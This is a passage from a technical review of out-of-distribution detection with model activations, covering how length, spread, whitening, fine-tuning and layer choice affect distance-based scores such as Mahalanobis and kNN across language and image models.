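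The ID and OOD texts often differed in length, and spam messages had 2.3 times as many tokens as ordinary ones on average. To control for this, Saghir sorted texts into bins by length and drew equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. The AUROC of a competing score, which combines the scatter of a text's token vectors with their drift between layers, then fell from 0.919 to 0.530 on spam and from 0.836 to 0.455 on jailbreaks, so most of its apparent success probably came from length. The trajectory distance's AUROC on spam hardly changed, going from 0.828 to 0.848. However, matching kept only 30% of the spam data, so these results apply only to lengths that both groups share.

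Spam and ordinary messages differ in length, and a spam detector may reasonably use that difference. But an engineer who wants to know whether the detector responds to anything else needs to compare spam with ordinary messages of the same length.

With lengths matched, the trajectory distance ranked several groups backward on new data:

| OOD texts | Distance | Classifier trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
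| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |
| Toxic online comments (Civil Comments) | 0.467 | 0.555 |

The classifier was linear and used the same nine numbers. For hateful tweets, the 95% confidence interval for the distance runs from 0.405 to 0.492, which excludes chance level. For toxic conversations, it runs from 0.374 to 0.540, so that reversal could be due to chance.

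On hateful tweets, reversing the distance score gives an AUROC of only 0.556, compared with 0.644 for the classifier trained on all nine numbers. Saghir also trained a classifier on the distance alone, allowing it to fit any smooth curve, and got 0.547. Reducing the nine numbers to one distance therefore lost much of the useful information. But 0.644 is also weak, so the nine numbers contained only modest information about hatefulness.

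Saghir also used labels to choose the nine features, starting with 21 candidates and repeatedly dropping one to keep the set that best separated the groups in the four original tasks. The Civil Comments and irony tests matter because Saghir fixed the features and the direction of the score before extracting any features from the final test data. A first stage on Civil Comments, with 500 comments per group, was inconclusive at 0.478. A second, with 1,000 per group, gave the 0.467 in the table (interval 0.448 to 0.487). In practice, a score this close to 0.5 is useless rather than misleading. The classifier's 0.555 on the same comments is also inconclusive. It was trained on the conversations and tweets, so what it learned may not apply to other sources.

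Ten earlier evaluations on other datasets showed no other significant reversal. The distance did better than chance in five of them, including a score of 0.792 on encyclopaedia topics, and the other five were inconclusive.

These nine numbers only summarise the activations, so the summary might have caused the failure. Saghir checked this with a more common method, which averages the final-layer token vectors and takes the cosine distance to the ten nearest ID texts. This method had a higher AUROC than the trajectory distance on spam, at 0.891, but its AUROC on toxic conversations was 0.302, even further below chance. Only 62 conversations per group remained after matching, but the result shows that ordinary activation distances can also rank a group backward.

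### How a group with a farther centre gets lower scores

In all four original tasks, the centre of the OOD group was farther from the reference mean than the centre of the ID test group was. The distance could still rank the OOD texts as more familiar because it also depends on how widely each group is spread.

Let $\mu$ be the reference mean, $P$ the matrix that weights the directions (for Mahalanobis distance, the inverse covariance), and $\nu$ the mean of the group being scored. Write $z-\mu = (z-\nu)+(\nu-\mu)$ and expand the squared distance:

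$$(z-\mu)^\top P(z-\mu) = (z-\nu)^\top P(z-\nu) + 2(z-\nu)^\top P(\nu-\mu) + (\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu).$$

Averaged over the group, the middle term is zero, because the average of $z-\nu$ is zero. That leaves

$$\mathbb E\big[(z-\mu)^\top P(z-\mu)\big] = \underbrace{(\nu-\mu)^\top P(\nu-\mu)}_{\text{displacement of the centre}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{tr}(PC)}_{\text{spread around the centre}},$$

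where $C$ is the group's covariance matrix. The identity holds for any group with a finite variance, Gaussian or not.

In a one-dimensional example, the reference mean is 0 and $P=1$. Two ID points lie at −3 and 3, so their displacement is 0, their spread is 9, and their mean squared distance is 9. Two OOD points lie at −1 and 3, with their centre at 1, so their displacement is 1, their spread is 4, and their mean squared distance is 5. The OOD group's centre is farther from the reference mean, but its average score is lower. Its AUROC is 0.25, since one OOD point is closer to the reference mean than both ID points and the other ties with both.

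The measurements on hateful tweets follow the same pattern. Compared with ordinary tweets, their displacement was larger by 0.38 but their spread was smaller by 2.08, so their mean squared distance was lower by about 1.69. For spam, displacement was larger by 5.09 and spread by 4.34, so both terms correctly raised the score. Saghir doesn't explain why the hateful tweets were more tightly grouped. A plausible reason is that they cover fewer subjects than ordinary tweets.

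To test whether spread really changes the rankings, Saghir moved every OOD point towards or away from the centre of its own group until the two groups had equal spread:

| OOD texts | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations | 0.457 | 0.572 |
| Hateful tweets | 0.444 | 0.545 |
| Civil Comments | 0.467 | 0.488 |
| Spam | 0.742 | 0.636 |

Equalising spread expands an OOD group that was tighter than the ID group, moving many of its points farther from the reference. Spam was more spread out than ordinary messages, so equalising shrank it and removed part of the difference that the distance had detected.

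The small change for Civil Comments has another explanation. In the one-dimensional example, equal spread requires multiplying the OOD points' distances from their own centre by 1.5, which moves them to −2 and 4. Their mean squared distance from the ID centre becomes 10, higher than the ID group's 9. But one OOD point is still closer to that centre than both ID points, so AUROC rises only to 0.5. AUROC compares individual scores, and a few large distances can raise an average without changing many comparisons. This happened with Civil Comments, where the OOD group's mean squared distance rose above the ID group's but AUROC stayed below 0.5. An engineer can't use the procedure as a repair, since it requires knowing which inputs are OOD.

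Similar failures occur outside language. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested Mahalanobis distance on altered brain recordings. It worked comparatively well when the recordings were resampled or their channels shuffled, but did consistently worse than guessing when a filter removed the slow waves. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) found that image models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 pictures.

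### A few directions can dominate a distance

Even without a difference in spread, a distance can miss a change in one direction because other directions vary much more. Suppose activations are Gaussian with 100 independent directions, one with variance 100 and the others with variance 1. The squared Euclidean distance from the centre then averages 199, with a standard deviation of about 142. If a new domain shifts activations by 3 units, or 3 standard deviations, in one of the small directions, the average squared distance rises by only 9. That is 0.06 of the distance's standard deviation, which is far too little to detect from the distance. A classifier trained with labels could use that one direction to separate the domains well.

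Sehwag and colleagues found this pattern in their 2021 comparison of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, described earlier. They computed an AUROC along one principal direction of the activations at a time, and the highest-variance directions separated the two datasets least.

*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) describes a related pattern in a classifier with ten classes. The nine highest-variance directions in its activations were enough to classify CIFAR-10 images with 94.1% accuracy, as good as all 512. The other 503 gave 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. But OOD images varied more than ID images along those 503 directions, so directions that are nearly useless for classification can still help detect OOD images.

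Cosine similarity can also hide differences between activations when they all share a large value. For example, the vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but removing the first coordinate lowers it to 0. The shared value doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

Language models have such coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined single-token vectors in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, one coordinate out of 768 accounted for over 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. A constant coordinate would raise every similarity without changing which pairs are most alike, so they also removed the largest coordinates and measured how much the similarities changed. After they removed one coordinate from BERT's second-to-last layer,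 the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. Euclidean distance gave similar results.

The dominant coordinates were not the ones that mattered most to the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardised every coordinate to the same mean and variance, cosine similarity agreed better with human judgments of how similar words are.

Newer models differ in how much of their variance lies in a few directions. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the principal directions needed to explain most of the variance at each layer. The middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia needed very few. The largest activations in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, where variance was less concentrated. Even where a few directions held nearly all the variance, classifiers could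 still read a word's grammatical form, such as past tense or plural, with accuracy that stayed near 0.9 or higher for English.

### Length can be one of those directions

According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), the extreme values in language models typically occur at a single token and stay largely the same across inputs. When token vectors are averaged, a coordinate that is 8,000 at one token and near 0 at the others comes to about 400 in a 20-token text and 80 in a 100-token text. This difference comes only from length, but it could easily outweigh differences in content. Leaving the token with the extreme value out of the average would avoid the problem.

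Text length can also correlate strongly with a single coordinate. *SPARTA* (2025) found a correlation of −0.956 over 790 texts for one coordinate of SONAR, a model that turns sentences into vectors. Randomly chosen coordinates had an average absolute correlation of 0.20.

*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) provides the best evidence that this can produce a false finding. An earlier study by Liu used averaged activations from the language model DeBERTa-v3 to measure whether political discussions on Reddit were becoming more alike. It reported that conservatives' comments became more similar after late 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while liberals' comments changed much less. Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random comment of about the same length, which removed any link to its author, subject or date. The replacements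 reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

They also took 20,000 comments and cut each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. The mean cosine similarity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the reported change among conservatives. The leading principal direction accounted for 99.9% of the similarity. Training a model specifically to compare sentences did not always prevent this effect of length. BGE's mean similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while mpnet's stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

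*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes such effects to averaging over passages whose meaning changes partway through, rather than to length itself. Even if that is right, an engineer comparing short texts with long ones faces the same confound and needs to match their lengths.

### What rescaling changes

Whitening rescales the principal directions of the reference data so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Euclidean distance after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance. In the example with 100 directions, the squared distance then averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, so the added 9 is 0.64 standard deviations instead of 0.06. This is a large improvement, but chance variation in the other 99 directions still obscures the signal.

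Whitening makes detection worse when the change is in the high-variance direction. A shift of 3 standard deviations in that direction is 30 units, which adds 900 to the squared Euclidean distance, more than 6 times the standard deviation of that squared distance. After whitening, the same shift adds only 9.

Real networks include both cases. With CIFAR-100 as the reference and CIFAR-10 as OOD, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that the 120 highest-variance directions separated the collections and the rest did not. This is the opposite of the pattern that Sehwag and colleagues found. The uninformative directions made up much of the Mahalanobis score, and AUROC was only 0.750. The proposed repair, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference data:

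$$s(z) = \min_c\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big] - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ describe the reference data as a whole. Directions that don't distinguish the classes contribute about equally to both terms, so their contributions largely cancel.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that the directions useful for detection vary between image networks, even with the same reference data. Some networks reached nearly their best FPR95 with a few high-variance directions, while others needed almost all of their directions. One network did best when using mainly its low-variance directions.

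Dividing each activation by its length corrects a different distortion, the tendency of inputs with short activations to look familiar. When Müller and Hein lengthened the OOD activations in SwinV2-B, detection improved. Normalisation lowered that classifier's FPR95 from 58.2% to 31.3%. Of 17 kinds of very simple artificial images, ten had an FPR95 of 10% or more with the original score, and none did with the normalised score.

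Across 44 networks, normalisation lowered average FPR95 from 42.5% to 34.9%, but it raised FPR95 by two to three points in three of the networks. In two of those three, activation lengths already varied about as much as the Gaussian model predicts, so there was little to correct. Janiak and colleagues proposed a more flexible version that divides by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$, where $\beta=0$ leaves the activations unchanged and $\beta=1$ is ordinary normalisation. The best $\beta$ depended on the network and dataset, but they could usually choose a good value from ID data alone.

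In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) whitened what remains of an activation after removing the ordinary variation. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation $z$ and reconstructs it as $\hat z$, on ID activations only. The residual $r = z-\hat z$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Earlier methods scored an input by the length of $r$, whereas MaRS uses its squared Mahalanobis distance, $r^\top\Sigma^{-1}r$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of ID residuals.

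Comparing these scores cleanly tests the third view, because both use the same reconstruction errors. On medical images, including tissue samples, chest X-rays and skin lesions, the average AUROC rose from 0.816 with length to 0.860 with MaRS. On one dataset examined more closely, the ratio of OOD to ID error was 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. MaRS was only slightly better than normalised Mahalanobis distance, which averaged 0.853. Normalising the activations first made MaRS worse, because it flattened the differences in variance that the method relies on. On skin lesions, even MaRS reached only 0.592.

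A correction can also introduce a new error. When Liu and Shu subtracted the mean activation from the DeBERTa vectors and renormalised them, similarity no longer rose steadily with length. It was 0.337 for 10-word texts, 0.026 for 40-word texts and 0.321 for 150-word texts. In a separate check on a well-known experiment, the same correction reversed a real effect.

### What a labelled classifier knows that a detector does not

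Defenders of distance reply that this comparison is unfair because the classifier was trained on labelled hateful tweets and the detector was not. The classifier's success therefore does not show that any unsupervised score could do as well.

Any score fitted to ID data alone, whatever distance it uses, ranks some group of OOD inputs backward. If the OOD inputs resemble the half of the ID inputs with the lowest scores, a random OOD input outranks a random ID input only a quarter of the time, so AUROC is 0.25. Someone with labels could reverse the score and get 0.75, but an engineer who reversed it in advance would get 0.25 on OOD inputs that resemble the other half.

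Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves more general impossibility theorems of this kind but notes that their conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) helps explain why detectors often work anyway. Learning may be impossible if one guarantee has to cover every case uniformly, but it is often possible under a weaker, non-uniform standard.

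Even a few OOD examples provide some of the missing information. Sehwag and colleagues gave a version of their detector one to five examples from each OOD class. This version scores an input by its distance from the reference data minus its distance from the OOD examples, so an input scores high if it is closer to the OOD examples. This improved detection, but it requires knowing which kind of unfamiliar data to expect. The same objection applies to the gain Li and colleagues got by using OOD images to help choose components.

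The reply fails where a different score that also uses only ID data recovers the information. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tried to detect CNN and Daily Mail articles using a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. Mahalanobis distance between averaged token vectors had an AUROC of 0.690. Their method, also trained only on ID articles, used token vectors from the same model and reached 0.975, while FPR95 fell from 92.2% to 12.9%.

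Hofmann and colleagues achieved the improvement by replacing the average with several learned weighted averages, each of which gives more weight to tokens that point in a particular direction. Suppose every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. A weighted average that favours tokens near (1, 1) separates the two groups in this example. The gains were much smaller on English–French translation, where average FPR95 fell from 77.1% for the best earlier method to 70.4%.

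No ID-only score has yet corrected the rankings that Saghir found. For ironic tweets, Saghir chose an alternative in advance, the average distance to the ten nearest reference texts, and required an AUROC of at least 0.65 for success. The result was 0.415. Another score flagged texts that were unusually close to the reference mean as well as those unusually far from it. This raised AUROC on Civil Comments from 0.468 to 0.502, which is still chance, and lowered it on spam from 0.831 to 0.691. Normalising the nine features raised the Civil Comments result to 0.521, but the interval still included 0.5. For these groups, the labels may have supplied information that no description of ordinary texts contains.

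## How training, layer and kind of shift change the result

The experiments behind the three views used different networks, read different layers and tested for different kinds of shift, which may explain some of the disagreement. Checking this requires changing one of these choices while holding the rest fixed, as Uppaal and colleagues did for training.

### One language model before and after fine-tuning

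They took activations from the penultimate layer of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to fill in missing words, and tested nine pairs of reference and OOD data. In seven pairs, the reference was 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, and the OOD data came from other collections, such as film reviews, image captions and requests to a digital assistant. The eighth pair was the two film-review collections mentioned earlier, and the ninth was the single news collection split by category.

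For each pair they compared the pretrained model with fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning means further training on the reference data, here for ten epochs, or passes through the data. One version learned to predict the class labels with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Another spent three epochs filling in missing words in the reference texts before it learned the labels. The last combined cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which pulls activations of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. With Mahalanobis distance, FPR95 for four of the pairs was:

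| Reference → OOD | Pretrained | Cross-entropy | Word filling, then cross-entropy | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups → RTE (sentence pairs that test logical inference) | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| Newsgroups → IMDB (long film reviews) | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| IMDB → SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| News → new categories of news | 93.9% | 46.7% | 50.2% | 46.7% |

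The pretrained model had an FPR95 of 0% in six of the seven newsgroup pairs, and every kind of fine-tuning made detection of another domain worse. For new categories within the news collection, fine-tuning helped. The pretrained model's AUROC was 0.550, barely above chance, and cross-entropy raised it to 0.877. (The paper prints the same eight figures for cross-entropy and contrastive training on this pair, so one set may be a copying error.)

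The pretrained model failed partly because of the choice of distance. Using kNN distance on the same activations gave an AUROC of 0.816 for the new categories, and fine-tuning raised this to 0.925. The pretrained activations therefore contained more information about the categories than Mahalanobis distance captured, although the kNN detector still wrongly accepted 84.5% of the new articles at the 95% setting.

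### From one domain cluster to many class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explained the reversal by measuring angles between activations. In the pretrained model, the centres of the news categories were 3.1° apart on average, while articles lay 9.2° from the centre of their own category. The collection formed one cluster, and the new categories fell inside it. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the centres were 88.7° apart and articles lay 33.9° from their own centre. Articles within each category had spread out, but the distance between categories had grown much more.

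An invented one-dimensional example shows how fine-tuning can make one shift easier to detect and another harder. Suppose two known news categories have centres at 0 and 1 in the pretrained model, each with a standard deviation of 2. A new category is centred at 0.5, and recipes lie near 20. Distance to the nearest centre detects the recipes but not the new category. Suppose fine-tuning then moves the known centres to −10 and 10 without changing the spread of either category. If the new category stays near 0, it is now 5 standard deviations from both centres. But if the recipes move to 6, they are only 2 standard deviations from the nearest centre.

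In the real model, before fine-tuning, new articles were on average 0.1° farther from their nearest category centre than familiar articles. After one epoch, they were 12.2° farther. For data from other domains, detection got worse with more training. When the reference was newsgroups and the OOD data came from RTE, the version that began with word filling had an AUROC of 0.955 after one epoch of label training and 0.919 after ten. Uppaal and colleagues therefore suggested stopping early. Training only a new output layer leaves the activations unchanged, but it gave at most 61% classification accuracy, compared with 86% for fine-tuning the whole network.

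These results support the second view in that training on labels changed which differences distance could detect. An AUROC of 0.919 requires activations that still contain a good deal of information about the domain, so the results don't show that fine-tuning erased that information.

The domains compared here also differ in more than subject. A newsgroup post and a single sentence about a film differ in length and format, and Saghir's length-matched tests showed how much such differences can inflate a score. The pretrained model had the most trouble separating newsgroup posts from IMDB reviews, which are also long, informal and written by ordinary users. This is consistent with form having contributed to the near-perfect results.

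### Larger language models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, ran similar tests on LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Without fine-tuning, Mahalanobis distance again detected other domains almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of at most 0.7% at every size. To test new classes, they used half of the types of banking or travel requests to a digital assistant as the reference and treated the rest as OOD. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model wrongly accepted 56.8% of the new banking requests and 68.0% of the new travel requests, compared with 25.5% and 18.2% for the largest model. The 30-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on banking than the 13-billion-parameter one, so detection of new classes didn't improve steadily with size.

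Fine-tuning the smallest model lowered its errors on new requests to 23.1% for banking and 4.5% for travel. Unlike in RoBERTa, fine-tuning barely harmed the detection of other domains, where FPR95 stayed below 0.5%. Liu and colleagues had trained the model to write the name of the class, so it was still predicting words. When they replaced its output layer with a classifier, detection of other domains got worse as training went on.

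Liu and colleagues' plots show that training the model to write class names also split the reference data into class clusters, but the OOD texts stayed well away from all of them. Splitting a domain therefore harms detection only when OOD texts end up among the new clusters. Liu and colleagues trained small added matrices and kept the original weights frozen, whereas the RoBERTa experiment updated every layer. That difference may explain part of their better result.

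Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested two newer models, the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. For each text, they kept the ten strongest features at every layer. They learned from reference texts which features in one layer tend to follow those in the layer before, and gave high anomaly scores to texts with unusual sequences.

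In these tests, the kind of shift did not reliably predict how hard it was to detect. With newsgroups as the reference, the smaller model wrongly accepted 3.3% of RTE texts but 62.4% of IMDB reviews. It accepted only 15.3% of new request types in SNIPS, a small collection of voice commands, even though they came from the same domain as the reference. On CLINC150, where the reference covers 150 narrow request types, it accepted 83.3% of requests outside them, and the larger model accepted 48.3%. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute these high rates to features too coarse to separate such narrow categories.

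Some errors look reasonable. With business news as the reference, the science and technology articles that scored as most familiar were mainly about company earnings, including one on higher profits at Intel. The IMDB result is harder to justify, because another score detected the difference easily. That score compared the model's word probabilities with those of a version fine-tuned on newsgroups, and it had an FPR95 of 0.7% on the same reviews.

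Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and both versions are small compared with the leading models of 2026. The LLaMA results suggest that larger models separate new classes better, but they do not show how large the gap still is in current systems.

### When the other domain is a close neighbour

Near-perfect detection of other domains also depends on how different the domains are. The BBC summariser that Hofmann and colleagues tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles also faced three other sources. With Mahalanobis distance, the results were:

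| OOD source | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 92.2% |
| Newsroom (articles from many publishers) | 0.864 | 64.0% |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 2.4% |
| Chat conversations | 0.998 | 0.2% |

All four are domain shifts, but the two news sources are much harder to detect than the other two. The first view predicts this ordering, since the distance was smaller for the more similar sources. However, the distance would be almost useless as a filter for articles from another publisher. The paper's method of weighting tokens recovered most of the needed information from the same model, so the failure doesn't come from missing information.

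### Which layer to read

An engineer can test several layers of a network without retraining it. Del and colleagues did this for their translation model and for XLM-R, clustering 3,000 sentences from each of four sources at every layer. In the translation model, the initial word vectors separated the sources poorly, but separation improved over the six encoder layers. The translation model's clusters were purer than XLM-R's at all six. They were also slightly purer after the first epoch of training than after the sixtieth. Del and colleagues suggest that the model quickly learns which words are typical of each source and later moves towards the more abstract properties that translation requires. RoBERTa similarly became worse at detecting other domains during fine-tuning, though it was trained for a different task.

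Each layer of a text-reading network computes its token vectors from those of the layer before, so by the data processing inequality, the full set of vectors at a later layer can't contain more information about the source than the full set at an earlier one. If clusters become purer with depth, the network must have rearranged the information or moved it into a form that survives averaging over tokens. This favours the third view, at least for differences between layers.

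Layer sweeps in language models disagree about where domains separate best. Tathe (2026), in *LACE*, clustered 600 scientific, news and dialogue texts at all 12 layers of GPT-2. Purity was high in the early layers, dropped to 0.67 around the middle and recovered near the end. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, by contrast, Shaheen and Mendelson found that texts from the same domain had most in common in the middle layers. They compared the ten strongest features of two texts, $A$ and $B$, with the overlap

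$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

which is 5/15, or 0.33, if the texts share five features.

The two results may not conflict, because the measures differ. Shaheen and Mendelson acknowledge that overlap within one domain would also rise if every text in every domain activated the same features. The GPT-2 result is also open to question, because Tathe used a fixed cosine distance to decide when a text belongs in a cluster, and GPT-2's middle layers concentrate their variance in very few directions. If that makes texts look more alike, the method may form fewer clusters, which lowers purity even if the domains remain separable.

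Other studies find domain structure over a wide range of depths. Plots in *Embracing Anisotropy* show clusters by subject at layers 2, 8 and 19. *Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that the spread of values within the last token's activation differed by domain and grew in deeper layers. Part of that growth could come from activations getting larger overall.

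The result also depends on what counts as one data point, such as a single token or a whole passage. *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation* (2026) examined the nearest neighbours of activations from mathematics, medicine and satellite imaging. Image activations grouped by domain more than by any other property tested. Activations of single text tokens grouped slightly more by part of speech than by domain, so a noun in a medical text was often close to nouns from other domains. Averaging activations over a passage would cancel much of that grammatical variation.

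### Combining layers

For images, *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) compared the layers of seven kinds of network and found that the final layer was usually the best single choice. However, the paper scored each layer by passing its activations through the part of the network that normally takes the final layer as input, then measuring confidence. That part was never trained on earlier layers, so the comparison favours the final layer and gives little evidence about distances measured directly at the others.

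Averaging the scores of a few selected layers improved detection most in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With ImageNet as the reference, it lowered average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7% in one version of CLIP. The effect depended on the shift, with FPR95 falling from 57.3% to 25.5% for photographs of textures but rising from 37.4% to 45.6% for one collection of scenes. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that several hidden layers of a smaller network, ResNet-18, detected OOD images better than its output did, but the best layer varied with the kind of OOD data.

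An engineer who doesn't know which shift to expect therefore can't know which layer to choose. *TrustMix* (2026) avoids the choice by computing Mahalanobis distance after each of the network's $m$ blocks of layers and averaging the results,

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} s_b(x).$$

In deeper networks, an unweighted average of the distances across blocks gave a better signal than the last layer alone. Blocks with large distances still affect this average more than the others do.

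### Directions that the classifier ignores

Training can also affect some directions within a layer more than others. A classifier's last step multiplies the activation $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score per class. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, $a$ has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 classes, so there are at least 1,048 independent directions in which $a$ can move without changing any class score. For example, if activations had two coordinates and the class scores depended only on the first, activations at (5, 1) and (5, −3) would get the same prediction even though the distance between them is 4.

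Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used this to divide activations into two parts. They factorised the weight matrix as

$$W = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $V$ are directions in activation space and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ give each direction's effect on the class scores. The directions with the largest effect form the decisive part and the rest form the insignificant part. They placed the boundary where the two parts of the training activations had nearly equal average lengths. They then scored images by cosine similarity to the most similar training images, using one part or the whole activation:

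| Part of the activation | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Insignificant | 0.675 | 0.927 |

For far OOD images, detection worked best using the directions that matter least to the classifier, and adding the decisive directions made it worse. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pulls all images, familiar or not, towards the known classes along the decisive directions but has little effect along the others. This gives some support to both the second and third views, because training shaped part of the activation around the task, while useful information remained in another part and was diluted by ordinary similarity.

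For near-OOD images, the whole activation did best, followed by the decisive part and then the insignificant part. Isolating the decisive part showed a clear benefit with a different score, which rescales the activation and then measures how strongly the classifier responds. Restricting that score to the decisive part raised its near-OOD AUROC from 0.814 to 0.849 but lowered its far-OOD AUROC from 0.965 to 0.936. Combining the restricted score with similarity in the insignificant part gave 0.842 for near OOD and 0.970 for far OOD.

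When Zöngür and colleagues used the directions with the least variance instead of the insignificant directions, which have little influence on the classifier, far-OOD AUROC was only 0.716. The advantage of insignificant directions also varied by network. On a different set of four image collections, similarity in those directions gave an average AUROC of 0.899 in ResNet-50 but 0.762 in MobileNetV2. In MobileNetV2, it worked well for textures (0.964) and poorly for photographs of places (0.648).

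### Comparing many scores and networks

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested whether such patterns hold more widely. They compared 22 scores on two main networks and four sets of reference images. They divided the OOD collections into near, mid and far by their distance from the reference in CLIP's activations. A collection's label therefore depends on the reference set. Pictures of house numbers counted as mid for CIFAR-10 but far for TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

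In VGG-13, which was trained from scratch, scores based on the classifier's outputs were the most reliable for near OOD. Scores based on an activation's position relative to class centres or decision boundaries became more competitive for mid and far OOD. In the other network, a vision transformer pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned, no family of scores dominated for near OOD. For larger shifts, the best scores in that network mostly measured what remains of an activation after removing the main directions of the reference data.

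They link the difference to neural collapse. VGG-13's classes were close to the collapsed arrangement, so class centres described them well, whereas the transformer's were much less collapsed. Trained networks with similar geometry tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70. Changing how VGG-13 was trained kept the broad pattern but changed some of the best-performing scores. With one method, which let the network abstain from a prediction, Mahalanobis distance became one of the best scores for far OOD.

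The study can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture, because the network trained from scratch and the pretrained network had different architectures. The link to geometry was less useful outside the original kind of network. A rule learned from VGG-13 selected good scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network, but for 47 ImageNet models and for fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well as the rule's shortlist.

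### Training and shift side by side

The table below gives FPR95 with Mahalanobis distance. The RoBERTa figures come from Uppaal and colleagues, the LLaMA figures from Liu and colleagues, and the summariser's from Hofmann and colleagues. The last two rows give Yang and colleagues' averages for single-domain image classifiers, which lose domain information, and for DINOv2, which has the opposite weakness. The studies used different data for each model, so the useful comparisons are between versions of the same model and between the two columns of a row. A dash marks a shift that the study did not test.

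| Network and training | Other domains | New classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, pretrained only | 0–1.2% | 93.9% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned with cross-entropy | 8.7–61.8% | 46.7% |
| LLaMA (7 billion), pretrained only | 0% | 56.8% and 68.0% |
| LLaMA (7 billion), fine-tuned to write class names | 0.3–0.4% | 23.1% and 4.5% |
| Summariser trained on BBC news | 0.2–92.2% | – |
| ResNet-50, trained to classify one domain | 25.6% | 70.1% |
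| DINOv2, pretrained only | 1.1% | 81.2% |

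## Whether finer clustering improves detection

After choosing a network and a layer, an engineer must also choose $K$, the number of clusters to divide the reference activations into. Detectors differ widely in $K$. Sehwag and colleagues used one cluster for a whole dataset, Lee and colleagues used one per labelled class, and Yahiaoui and colleagues used about 70 for a class of 5,000 images. If distance misses unfamiliar inputs because the clusters are too coarse, a larger $K$ should help.

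### What a larger K can gain

If a reference set covers several kinds of data, its activations often have several modes, or separate dense regions. Suppose activations have one coordinate and the reference set is half news articles, centred at 0, and half recipes, centred at 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single Gaussian fitted to the whole set has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25+1}\approx 5.1$. A legal opinion at 5 gets the lowest possible anomaly score, although almost no reference document lies near it. With a separate Gaussian for each of the two clusters, the legal opinion is 5 standard deviations from both centres.

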